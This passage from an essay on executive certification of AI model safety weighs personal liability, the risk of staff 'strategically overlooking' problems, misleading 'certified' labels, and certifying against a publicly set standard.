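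Tsetis expects personal liability to make executives insist that problems reach them early instead of "getting smoothed over on the way up". That seems plausible to me, though it rests on one man's experience at a supplements company. But liability can also encourage people to ignore problems. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, even as it formally complied with safety procedures. An executive who wants a clean certificate could teach her staff the same habit. The clauses on doubtful results and dissent make this harder, because employees can see when their warnings have been left out and can tell the regulator.

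A weak certificate could do harm if people mistook it for a strong one. Many customers will take "certified" to mean "safe" without reading the clauses. The law could forbid companies from advertising the certificate as evidence of safety, and the public version could begin with the limits in clause 5.

If a law required executives to sign the stronger statement, "this model is safe", honest executives would have to refuse, so the law would in effect ban only them from launching models. Some people would welcome a ban on models that nobody can vouch for, and the sceptical argument supports their view. But a legislature that wants such a ban should enact it openly, so that it also binds executives who would sign anyway.

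It could also strengthen the weak statement by improving the standard behind it. If a public body decided how much risk was acceptable and which tests a developer had to pass, an executive could certify that a model met that standard, much as a Qualified Person does for a batch of medicine. She still would not know that the model was safe, but she would no longer be certifying compliance with rules her own company wrote.
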